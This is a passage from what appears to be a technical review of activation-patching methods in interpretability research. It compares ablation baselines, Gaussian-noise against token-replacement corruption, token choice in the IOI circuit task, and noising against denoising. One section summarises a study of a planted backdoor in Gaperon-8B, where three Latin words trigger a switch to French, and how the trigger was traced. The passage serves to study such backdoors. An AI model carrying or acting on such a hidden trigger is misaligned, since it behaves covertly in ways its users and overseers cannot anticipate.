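The higher peak could come partly from how Li and Janson trained the constant. They minimised the loss that remained after restoring the component under study, which favours high recovery. This would not explain the lower scores in the middle layers. However, we have no independent record of where GPT-2 XL stores these facts, so the sharper pattern may not be the more accurate one.

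### What an optimised constant can add

Li and Janson acknowledge that a constant chosen to minimise the loss may activate mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task, so it may not be a neutral way to represent a component's absence. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model with many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. The IOI circuit is some evidence against that argument, since its Backup Name Movers contribute little until other heads fail.

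Li and Janson tested whether trained constants could produce the behaviour from almost any set of components. They compared random IOI circuits of 400–500 edges with optimised ones. The average loss was 2.72 for random circuits and 0.18 for the optimised circuit under optimal ablation, and 4.53 and 0.26 under mean ablation. The constants improved random circuits considerably but did not bring them close to performing the task. They trained these constants for only 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000, though a smaller check suggested that random circuits would gain little from more training. The test does not show how much the constants contribute to a well-chosen circuit.

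Later work found that a circuit can have a low average loss and still fail to reproduce some of the model's behavior. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the manual IOI circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Each prompt was scored as a choice between the two names, and the model chose the wrong one on 884 of 100,000 prompts. With optimal ablation of the other heads, the circuit matched almost all of the model's correct choices but only 10.0% of its errors. It matched 15.2% of the errors under mean ablation and 40.6% under resample ablation.

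The model makes errors on less than 1% of the prompts, so reproducing them barely changes the average loss that the constants are chosen to minimise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that minimising the KL divergence does not ensure that a circuit reproduces the model's errors. The errors that the circuit failed to reproduce depended largely on heads outside it. In a separate test with mean ablation, restoring 63 outputs of omitted heads at particular positions raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75%.

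The 40.6% figure for resampling overstates how well it does, because resampling also makes the circuit less reliable. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's errors with correct answers on which its choice was equally close. The resampled circuit chose the wrong name on 40.0% of these errors, but also on 28.7% of the correct answers. The figures for optimal ablation were 10.2% and 1.6%. On the task of completing Python documentation, optimal ablation matched more of both the model's correct answers and its errors than mean ablation did, at least for the manual circuit.

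The result also depends on the loss. Li and Janson measure the ablated model's loss against the intact model's predictions, so no ablation can score better than the intact model. If they had measured it against the correct answers, replacing a Negative Name Mover head's output with the best constant could make the model more accurate, which would give the head a negative loss gap. They acknowledge that the two criteria may give very different results.

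### Constants or counterfactual swaps

Optimal ablation measures how well the model can perform without any information from a component, whereas a counterfactual swap measures what the component contributes to telling one prompt from another. In a swap, pushing the model towards the other prompt's answer shows that the component carries the answer, so it is not a side effect to minimise.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) favour counterfactual swaps in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, partly because swaps set components only to values that real inputs produce. They found circuits with a gradient-based method, using three kinds of replacement, then tested every circuit with counterfactual swaps. The scores below measure how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's across a range of circuit sizes. Zero is best, and random circuits score between 0.72 and 0.75.

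| Task and model | Mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual replacements to score best, since the test used the same kind of replacement as the search. The order was different on a model with a known IOI circuit, where the score measures how well a method separates true edges from the rest. Mean replacements scored 0.78, optimal 0.77 and counterfactual 0.73, out of a possible 1. The team also tested a simplified form of optimal ablation, training the constants separately from the circuit search to save compute and using cross-entropy on the task data as the loss.

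Mueller and colleagues did not run optimal ablation on Gemma-2 2B or Llama-3.1 8B because they judged it too slow for larger models. Li and Subramani list it as an alternative to zero ablation but did not run it.

Swaps also require the two prompts to line up token by token. In Li and Janson's example, "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of", the word "not" shifts every later token, so a swap at any of those positions inserts the representation of a different word. Optimal ablation can use the same constant at every position, as Li and Janson did in their circuit experiments. This makes it easier to apply to ordinary text, where matched prompts are hard to construct.

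### Ablating to the most common activation

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation, a way to choose a constant that takes less computation. Their working hypothesis is that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and moves away from that value when it detects a feature. Peak ablation estimates the default as the neuron's most common activation. The researcher sorts the neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins of equal width, then replaces the activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin.

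The peak and the mean of a neuron's output distribution can differ when the distribution is lopsided. If a neuron outputs 0 on 90% of tokens and 10 on the rest, the peak is at 0 and the mean is 1, a value the neuron never takes. The choice of baseline is less clear for a neuron with two equal peaks, because either one could signal a feature.

Pochinkov and colleagues applied the method to individual dimensions of attention-head outputs, which they call attention neurons. They ablated random sets of these neurons in two language models that predict the next token (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), a language model that fills in hidden words (RoBERTa Large) and an image classifier (ViT Base). The table gives percentage accuracy with half the neurons ablated. For the language models, the resampling column shows the best of three versions, using activations from random characters, random tokens or generated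 text. For ViT, it uses activations from random pixels.

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 24.8 |
| ViT Base | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in all three language models, usually by a small margin. Pochinkov and colleagues found no significant difference between peak, mean and zero ablation in ViT. Most attention neurons have roughly symmetric distributions around zero, so the three constants are often close together. With 90% of the neurons ablated, however, RoBERTa's accuracy was highest with zeros (11.2%), followed by means (10.5%) and peaks (6.4%).

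The poor results for resampling are weak evidence about swaps between matched prompts, since the replacements came from random inputs. The study ablated neurons at random and measured only the total damage, so it did not test whether peak ablation identifies important neurons more accurately. It also left out optimal ablation, which by definition would do no more damage than peak ablation if the search found the best constants for the same data and loss.

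## Gaussian noise versus token replacement

The results of activation patching also depend on how the researcher makes the corrupted run. Gaussian noise corruption adds random noise to the embeddings of the prompt's key tokens, while symmetric token replacement swaps those tokens for similar ones. The two methods can identify different layers as important, even on the same model and facts.

### Causal tracing with noise

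In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a noise corruption procedure they called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) recalls facts. It has the usual clean, corrupted and patched runs, but all three use the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose answer is "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embedding of every token in the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, so it will probably answer incorrectly. In the patched run, the researcher keeps the noise but restores the clean activation at one layer and one token position, then checks whether the probability of "Seattle" rises.

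The noise takes this form:

$$e_i' = e_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\, (3\sigma)^2 I\big)$$

Here eᵢ is the embedding of subject token i, and σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings in a sample of text. The noise has nine times the variance of the embeddings, so about 90% of the variance in the corrupted embeddings comes from noise. Meng and colleagues repeated this with ten noise samples per prompt.

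*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tested 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single MLP layer had almost no effect, so the paper restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring a window of MLP layers centred on layer 17 raised the probability to 15.0%, recovering about a third of the loss. Restoring attention layers at that token recovered about a quarter as much. Attention mattered more in later layers, at the last token of the prompt.

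Meng and colleagues then checked whether the MLP layers were responsible for the effect at the subject. They restored the residual stream at the last subject token but held that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. When they held the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead, they saw no similar change.

From these results, they proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They found similar patterns in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters).

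### What token replacement leaves in place

Symmetric token replacement uses a second prompt with the same number of tokens, a similar subject and a different answer. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" can be paired with "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", where the answer is "Kyoto". The corrupted run is then an ordinary run on a natural prompt.

Noise can remove information that token replacement preserves. For example, if the original and replacement subjects are both buildings, token replacement misses a component that encodes only that the subject is a building. If noise erases that information, restoring it could partly recover the answer.

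An example with invented numbers shows when the methods agree. Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 5 when the prompt names the Eiffel Tower, −5 when it names the Colosseum, and 0 when noise hides the subject. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 10 under token replacement and 5 under noise. The table gives two components' contributions to the logit difference and their patching effects.

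| Component's output | Eiffel Tower | Colosseum | Noise | Effect under replacement | Effect under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the landmark | 1 | −1 | 0 | (1 + 1) / 10 = 0.2 | (1 − 0) / 5 = 0.2 |
| Same for both landmarks | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1) / 10 = 0 | (1 − 0) / 5 = 0.2 |

The methods agree about the component that distinguishes the landmarks, because scaling by the gap compensates for the larger change under token replacement. Only Gaussian noise detects the component with the constant output, much as zero ablation detects constant information that resample ablation misses. The example assumes that later layers work normally in the noisy run. If they don't, the methods can disagree about both components.

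### The factual recall peak

Zhang and Nanda compared the methods on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts from the datasets of Meng and colleagues. The model gave the correct answers an average probability of 49.0%. They used each prompt in a pair once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. They restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, usually in five neighbouring layers at a time.

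Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak in the effect near layer 16 under noise, as Meng and colleagues' account would predict, but the peak nearly vanished under token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher under noise. The difference appeared with both probability and logit difference as the metric, and GPT-2 large showed the same pattern.

Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the peak under noise is an illusion. Part of the peak could come from information that both subjects share, such as each being a landmark. However, the gap between the methods also appeared in the logit difference between two cities, which a component that raised all city logits equally would not change. Shared information could therefore explain that gap only if later layers need it to find the right city. Noise might also disrupt the rest of the model. Either way, the flatter curve under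 token replacement weakens the evidence that recall concentrates in the middle MLP layers, but it does not rule out that those layers contribute.

Noise does not always give the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-J on addition, subtraction and multiplication, using prompts with two worked examples and a third problem to complete. They corrupted the two numbers in the third problem, either by adding noise or by substituting random numbers from the same range, and restored one MLP layer at a time at the end of the prompt.

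For addition and subtraction, token replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. Zhang and Nanda call the sensitivity to the corruption method rather unpredictable. Researchers therefore cannot correct old results by assuming that noise always exaggerates how localised a computation is.

### Which heads each method finds on the IOI task

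For the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2, the second "John" in the example sentence. Token replacement changes it to "Mary", so the correct answer becomes "John". Noise corruption keeps "John" and adds noise to its embedding. Over 500 prompts, the average probability of the original answer fell from 48% to 13% under noise and to 3% under token replacement.

They then restored the clean output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, one at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean effect across all heads. The table compares the detected heads under three metrics. A minus sign marks a head whose restoration made the output worse.

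| Metric | Both methods | Token replacement only | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7, −11.10 | None | 3.0 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, −10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 3.0, −0.10, −11.10 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, −10.7, −11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 | −0.10 |

With logit difference, the two methods differ on only one head, 3.0, which helps detect the repeated name. With the other two metrics, token replacement detects an S-Inhibition head (8.10) and a Name Mover (9.9) that Gaussian noise misses. Every detected head belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues reported, but both methods miss most of that circuit, including the other two Name Movers.

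Some of these differences may be small, because a head whose effect barely changes can be just above the cut-off under one method and just below it under the other.

The result for head 0.10 is harder to dismiss because its sign is wrong. This Duplicate Token head normally helps the model, but under Gaussian noise, restoring its clean output appeared to hurt performance. The negative effect was large enough to detect with probability and KL divergence, and weaker with logit difference. Zhang and Nanda did not see it at all under token replacement.

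They found larger disagreements on the task of comparing years, which asks GPT-2 small to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17". For token replacement, they changed the last two digits of the first year to "01". With logit difference as the metric, token replacement identified five heads, four of which earlier researchers had also found. Noise identified only two of those four, along with six other heads. On Python documentation, the methods agreed on the two most important heads, but noise also identified many others when the metric was logit difference.

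### Evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise hides information and also may disrupt the layers that read the noisy embeddings, because these embeddings are unlike anything the model received in training. Head 0.10 fits this explanation, since it reads the noisy embeddings directly in the first layer and lost most of its usual attention from S2 to S1.

The Name Movers, much later in the model, also behaved differently under the two corruptions. On clean prompts, they gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Under token replacement, the names switched roles and the attention switched with them, so the mechanism still worked but led to the other answer. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to the originally correct name and 0.21 to the other name.

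A model that cannot detect which name is repeated might reasonably divide its attention between the two, so the near-even split is not enough to show that the mechanism is broken. But the two names together received only 0.47, less than the correct name alone received on clean prompts, which means some of the attention went elsewhere.

Restoring the clean values of the S-Inhibition heads gives stronger evidence. These heads normally steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name, so restoring them should lead the Name Movers to copy the correct name. This happened under token replacement, where the normalised logit difference rose to 1.04, slightly above the clean value of 1, and the Name Movers' attention returned almost to normal. Under noise, restoring the same heads brought the logit difference to only 0.49, and the attention did not recover.

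Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that the noisy run sends other corrupted information to the Name Movers, which the restored heads cannot correct. If so, an essential component can score poorly under noise because the corrupted model cannot use its clean output properly. They call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in one small model.

### How much noise to add

Noise corruption requires choosing a noise strength, which token replacement does not. The noise only dilutes the original embedding. When the noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, about a tenth of the variance in the corrupted embedding still comes from the original. When the two standard deviations are equal, half does, and the model may still identify the subject.

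Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation barely changed the model's answers, which left too small a gap to measure the effect of restoring anything. Uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ, which has three times the variance of the embeddings, produced effects large enough to trace but smaller than those of the standard method.

The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. Meng and colleagues also drew noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings. Its variance should be close to that of the one-standard-deviation noise, yet it disrupted recall enough for causal tracing. They concluded that their results hold under different noise configurations, but these tests do not show whether they hold without noise.

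Heimersheim and Nanda warn that corruption with Gaussian noise is highly sensitive to the noise level, and that a model can recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than the standard amount. They credit this finding to Zhang and Nanda, but that paper reports no such test. Meng and colleagues' comparison is therefore better evidence.

Even the standard amount of noise sometimes barely changes the answer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) added noise of three standard deviations to an analyst's presentation and measured the change in a model's numerical estimate. The recovery score divides by this change, which was almost zero in some conditions. Scores in those conditions could become extreme, so the paper capped the highest and lowest 5% of values.

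Another solution is to discard the prompts on which noise does too little. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, kept only facts with single-token answers and a large enough gap between the clean and noisy runs. They examined 390 facts to get 256 usable ones for one model, and 581 for another. Results from a sample filtered this way apply to facts that noise disrupts, which may not represent everything the model knows.

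### When no matching token exists

Noise remains useful because it needs only one prompt and works for a subject of any length. Token replacement needs a second prompt that lines up with the first token by token, which limits the experiments researchers can run. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, damaged prompts by replacing words, misspelling them, deleting them or adding distracting text. The study could not use position-by-position patching on prompts with deletions or additions. For prompts with replaced or misspelled words, it excluded every example in which the corruption changed the number of tokens.

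Similar tokens are easier to find in a small, formal vocabulary. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied transformers that produce mathematical formulas. The researchers decided which operators could stand in for each other, then replaced each target operator, such as sin, with a closely related one to avoid the unnatural activations that noise causes. A long passage like the analyst's presentation has no obvious replacement of equal length. Zhang and Nanda accept noise as an alternative in such cases.

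### Image pairs in place of noise

Images pose a similar problem because they have no words to swap. The first researchers to apply activation patching to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, added Gaussian noise to the image's embeddings. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2024) instead used pairs of natural images that differ in one respect. For example, the clean image shows a puppy lying on grass, the corrupted image shows a goat lying on grass, and the model must identify the animal.

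In BLIP and LLaVA, patching MLP layers showed effects in the early and middle layers when the corruption used image pairs, but only the last MLP layer stood out when it used noise. This is nearly the opposite of the result for GPT-2 XL, where noise produced a peak in the middle layers and token replacement flattened it.

Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because earlier work found that middle layers matter. But one of the studies they cite for this, Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, itself used noise, which weakens the argument. Their better evidence is that several noise-free methods gave similar results. Patterns from image pairs resembled those from swapping words in the text and those from using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to change a single feature of an image.

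Image pairs control for fewer differences than matched prompts do. For example, two photographs of animals on grass also differ in background and composition. Golovanevsky and colleagues expect this to matter little, because image models can recognise objects in varied surroundings. Edited images keep more of the scene the same, but the image generator sometimes adds errors such as extra fingers.

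### Tests on newer and larger models

Zhang and Nanda tested language models with at most 6 billion parameters. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods directly on a somewhat larger model, Gaperon-8B. The model's developers planted a hidden trigger in its training data. When three particular Latin words follow an English text, the model continues in French.

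Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's token embeddings with either pure noise or the embeddings of random common English words such as "the" and "of". The second method is looser than symmetric token replacement because the random words do not make a valid matched prompt, but it does give the model embeddings from its own vocabulary. The researchers then restored the residual stream at the last token and measured how much of the preference for French returned, using 30 prompts and five random corruptions of each.

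Recovery under noise and under word replacement agreed to within about 3 percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31, but at layer 3 it was 1% under noise and 47% under word replacement. The researchers' explanation is that heads in layers 4–7 are still collecting information from the trigger's tokens, and noise at those positions gives them meaningless input that degrades the restored signal. In a separate check, noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other degenerate text in 6 of 10 cases.

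Kulumba and colleagues conclude that noise preserves the overall structure of the circuit but inflates recovery at early layers. Their layer 3 figures show the opposite, with far lower recovery under noise. The figures also suggest that much of the trigger's signal reaches the last token earlier than the noise results imply. So the corruption method can still matter in an 8-billion-parameter model, at least in early layers, but this task is very different from recalling a fact.

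Recent work on factual recall still uses noise alone. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four newer models, including some that generate text by filling in masked tokens. With noise of three standard deviations, all four showed an effect at the last subject token in early-to-middle layers, mainly from the MLPs. This extends Meng and colleagues' finding to other kinds of model.

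Lu and colleagues used the same noise level on two larger models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. Each MLP layer in these models is made up of many smaller networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. The main pattern held when they changed the noise level, but they used only one sample of noise per fact. They also restored activations only at the last token of the prompt, so they did not test the claim about the last subject token. Neither study repeated its measurements with token replacement, so it is unclear whether the peak that nearly vanished in GPT-2 XL would remain in these newer models.

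## Which tokens the corrupted prompt changes

When researchers corrupt a prompt by replacing tokens, their choice of tokens affects which components patching can detect. Patching can detect a component only if its activation differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. If the activation is the same on both, patching it has exactly zero effect, however much the model relies on that component. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe patching as a way to trace the difference between two prompts.

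Three pairs of prompts about the Colosseum each change something different. In the first pair, the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark, so patching finds the components that identify the landmark and recall its location. The second pair uses an Italian version of the prompt, which keeps the landmark and changes the language. In the third pair, the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the corrupted prompt ends in "the country of" instead. This keeps both the landmark and the language the same, so patching finds the components that select which fact about the Colosseum to recall.

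The city and country prompts have the same tokens up to the word "city" or "country". In GPT-2 and similar models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so all activations before that word are identical for both prompts. Patching any component at the "Colosseum" tokens therefore has no effect, even though the model can't answer "Rome" without them.

Prompts with different subjects also share information. "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" both name a political leader and have a country as the answer. Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but misses any that encode only "political leader" or "the answer is a country".

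### What each IOI corruption traces

A researcher can change the three names in an IOI prompt in many ways. Heimersheim and Nanda list several for the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table gives the names in the order they appear.

| Change | Names in the corrupted prompt | Property traced |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | John, Mary, John | |
| Use new names in the same pattern | John, Alice, John; or Alice, Mary, Alice; or Alice, Bob, Alice | The values of the names |
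| Repeat the other name | John, Mary, Mary | The value and position of the indirect object |
| Swap the two names throughout | Mary, John, Mary | The value of the indirect object, but not its position |
| Change one name so that none repeats | John, Mary, Alice; or Alice, Mary, John | What is specific to IOI, such as whether a name repeats |
| Use three new names (ABC corruption) | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All relevant components |

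Both "John, Mary, Mary" and "Mary, John, Mary" change the answer to "John". In "John, Mary, Mary", the indirect object also moves from the second name to the first, so patching can detect components that encode its position. In "Mary, John, Mary", the indirect object is still the second name, so a component that encodes only its position gives the same output as it does on the original prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda say that "Mary, John, Mary" changes the positions of the names without changing which is the subject. However, the example changes the subject from John to Mary, and the property they list fits the example rather than their description. "Mary, John, John" would fit the description, and it traces the position of the indirect object but not its value.

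The answer to that prompt is still "Mary", so the logit difference would be similar in the clean and corrupted runs, and computing the patching effect would mean dividing by a number close to zero. The researcher would need another metric, such as how much attention a Name Mover head gives to the second name.

### Corrupting S2 or the first two names

Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of tokens to corrupt largely determines which IOI heads patching detects. When they corrupted S2, the second "John", every combination of corruption method and metric missed at least two of the three Name Movers. They then corrupted S1 and IO, the first two names, instead. For token replacement, they used two random names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to".

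The rest of the procedure stayed the same. The table shows which Name Movers they detected.

| Corruption method and metric | S2 corrupted | S1 and IO corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement, logit difference | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Token replacement, probability | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Token replacement, KL divergence | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Noise, logit difference | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Noise, probability | None | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
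| Noise, KL divergence | None | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |

When S1 and IO were corrupted, five of the six combinations found all three Name Movers, but none found any S-Inhibition, Induction or Duplicate Token heads. The only other heads they detected were the two Negative Name Movers, and only with logit difference. When S2 was corrupted instead, token replacement found three of the four S-Inhibition heads under every metric.

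Zhang and Nanda attribute the different results to the information each corruption traces. Replacing S2 with IO traces the value or position of the indirect object. Changing the values of S1 and IO in place highlights where the model processes those values, such as the Name Movers, which write them to the output.

The S-Inhibition heads may go undetected under token replacement because the corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary". "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats no name, so restoring an S-Inhibition head's clean output brings back a missing signal. But that signal only affects which name in the prompt the Name Movers copy. They might copy "Bob" more strongly, which does little for the score of "Mary". Restoring a Name Mover's own output adds "Mary" directly. When the researcher corrupts only S2, both original names remain in the prompt, and restoring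 the S-Inhibition heads can shift the Name Movers' attention back to "Mary".

The cut-off of two standard deviations may explain part of the improvement for the Name Movers. Large effects from S-Inhibition heads increase the standard deviation across all heads, which makes the cut-off harder for other heads to pass.

Wang and colleagues reported a circuit of 26 heads. With token replacement and logit difference, corrupting S2 detects seven of them, and corrupting S1 and IO detects five. Together, the two corruptions detect nine. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying different tokens where the task allows it, because this may give a more complete circuit.

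### Why Induction heads can disappear

In the circuit, the induction heads help signal that a name has occurred before. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that these heads' apparent importance depends on whether the corrupted prompt still repeats a name. They ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads by how much the logit difference fell when they patched each head's corrupted activations into the clean run.

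With ABC corruption, patching head 5.5, an Induction head, lowered the logit difference by 1.08 on average over 1,000 prompt pairs. Only head 8.6, an S-Inhibition head, had a larger effect (1.21). The other three Induction heads (6.9, 5.9 and 5.8) ranked 8th, 9th and 22nd. Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that symmetric token replacement would have left out the Induction heads, along with the Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads.

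An ABC prompt repeats no name, so patching in an Induction head's activation from that prompt removes the repetition signal. After a symmetric swap, one name still occurs twice, so the Induction heads still signal a repetition, and patching replaces one such signal with another. Vaidvanathan and colleagues say all three groups are visible under ABC corruption because of interaction effects, the part of a component's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model.

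Their argument about symmetric replacement is indirect. Under symmetric replacement, noising and denoising rank the heads in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.51 under ABC corruption. They therefore expect symmetric replacement to miss the heads that score poorly under denoising. When they ranked heads by denoising with ABC prompts, induction heads 5.9, 6.9 and 5.8 came 32nd, 52nd and 59th, outside the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit. Head 5.5 came 19th, so the argument is weaker for that head.

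How much the signal changes should depend on the exact swap. In "John, Mary, Mary", the repeated name is second instead of first, so the induction heads attend to a different position. In "Mary, John, Mary", the repeated name stays first and only its identity changes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe their symmetric corruption as swapping the name tokens, which could mean either of these swaps.

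Zhang and Nanda used "John, Mary, Mary" and detected Induction head 5.5 under all three metrics, but none of the other three. At least one Induction head can therefore still be detected under symmetric replacement.

If the corrupted prompt changes only S2, patching cannot detect the Previous Token heads. These heads copy information about S1 to the next token, and both prompts are identical up to that point. The heads' output there is therefore the same in both runs, so patching it has no effect.

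Symmetric replacement is less disruptive than noise because the corrupted prompt is also a valid task prompt. But a valid IOI prompt must repeat a name, so symmetric replacement can miss some of the components that detect repetition. A corrupted prompt closer to the task is therefore not always more informative. ABC prompts remove the repetition without noise and are still ordinary English sentences.

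*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the standard advice that a corrupted input should remove the relevant information and otherwise stay as similar as possible to the original. Symmetric replacement does both if the question is how GPT-2 represents the answer, but it leaves the relevant information in place if the question is how GPT-2 detects a repeated name.

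### When to use narrow or wide changes

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploration, when the researcher wants to learn what each component tracks. Their example is an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score for "Prize" when both words are present.

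If the corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones, patching corrupted activations into the clean run shows that every part matters, but not which word each part depends on. Replacing one word at a time shows which parts depend on that word. In the table, X and Y stand for random words.

| Patched activation | Effect with both words replaced | Effect with "X Peace" | Effect with "Nobel Y" |
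|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the head | Yes | Yes | No |
| Embedding of "Peace" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Output of the neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The head copies "Nobel" whatever the next word is, so its output is the same for "Nobel Peace" and "Nobel Y". The neuron needs both words, so changing either one changes its output.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the same approach to a real task, answering multiple-choice questions. It uses one corruption that swaps the symbol of the correct answer and another that swaps its content. A component that tracks only the symbol should respond to the symbol swap but not the content swap.

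Narrow changes also make the two directions of patching more similar in sensitivity, according to Heimersheim and Nanda. Restoring one clean component in a corrupted run often has too little effect to notice, while corrupting one component in a clean run often has a large effect. When the prompts differ in only one respect, most of the corrupted run is already correct, so a single clean component is more likely to restore the answer. Corrupting a component also does less damage, because less of its information changes.

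Two corruptions may identify different components even if the model has only one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues showed this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) by varying the input tokens rather than the corruption. The models' task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control set, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

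Circuits from different bands contained different edges, but in every model larger than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits, so a researcher comparing two corruptions needs to know how much the result varies when the corruption stays the same.

To confirm a proposed circuit, the researcher corrupts everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly computes, because a component missing from the proposed circuit can go unnoticed if its activation never changes.

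Suppose a proposed IOI circuit leaves out the heads that detect repetition. If the corrupted prompts only replace "John, Mary, John" with "Alice, Bob, Alice", those heads still signal that the first name repeats. The model could use that signal to predict the right name, and the incomplete circuit would pass the test. ABC prompts, which use three different names, remove the signal, so the same circuit should fail.

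Corrupted prompts that change several things at once are less useful for working out what a component does. When all three names change and the repetition disappears, a large effect could mean a head carries a name, its position or the fact that it repeats. Even ABC prompts leave some things constant, including the sentence template and the need for a name at the end.

Designers of circuit discovery benchmarks have to choose in advance how to change each prompt. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, pairs each prompt with a fixed counterfactual to keep evaluations consistent. This makes the scores of different methods easier to compare, but omitting a component whose activation is the same on both prompts does not lower a circuit's score.

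## Patching direction and interactions between components

Noising and denoising can lead to different conclusions about whether a component matters, because an activation can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. Noising measures how far a corrupted activation lowers the clean run's score, and denoising measures how far a clean activation raises the corrupted run's score. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour.

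### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a small circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. Suppose A and B both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the score is C's output. The table gives the score in all four runs when the researcher patches A. The last row adds a circuit in which C averages its two inputs.

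| What C computes | Clean run | Clean run, A corrupted | Corrupted run, A clean | Corrupted run | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average of A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

In the AND circuit, corrupting A breaks the behaviour, but restoring A in the corrupted run doesn't bring it back because B is still corrupted. In the OR circuit, the behaviour survives corrupting A because B is still clean, and restoring A in the corrupted run brings it back. Patching B gives the same results. Noising therefore detects both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, and denoising does the opposite.

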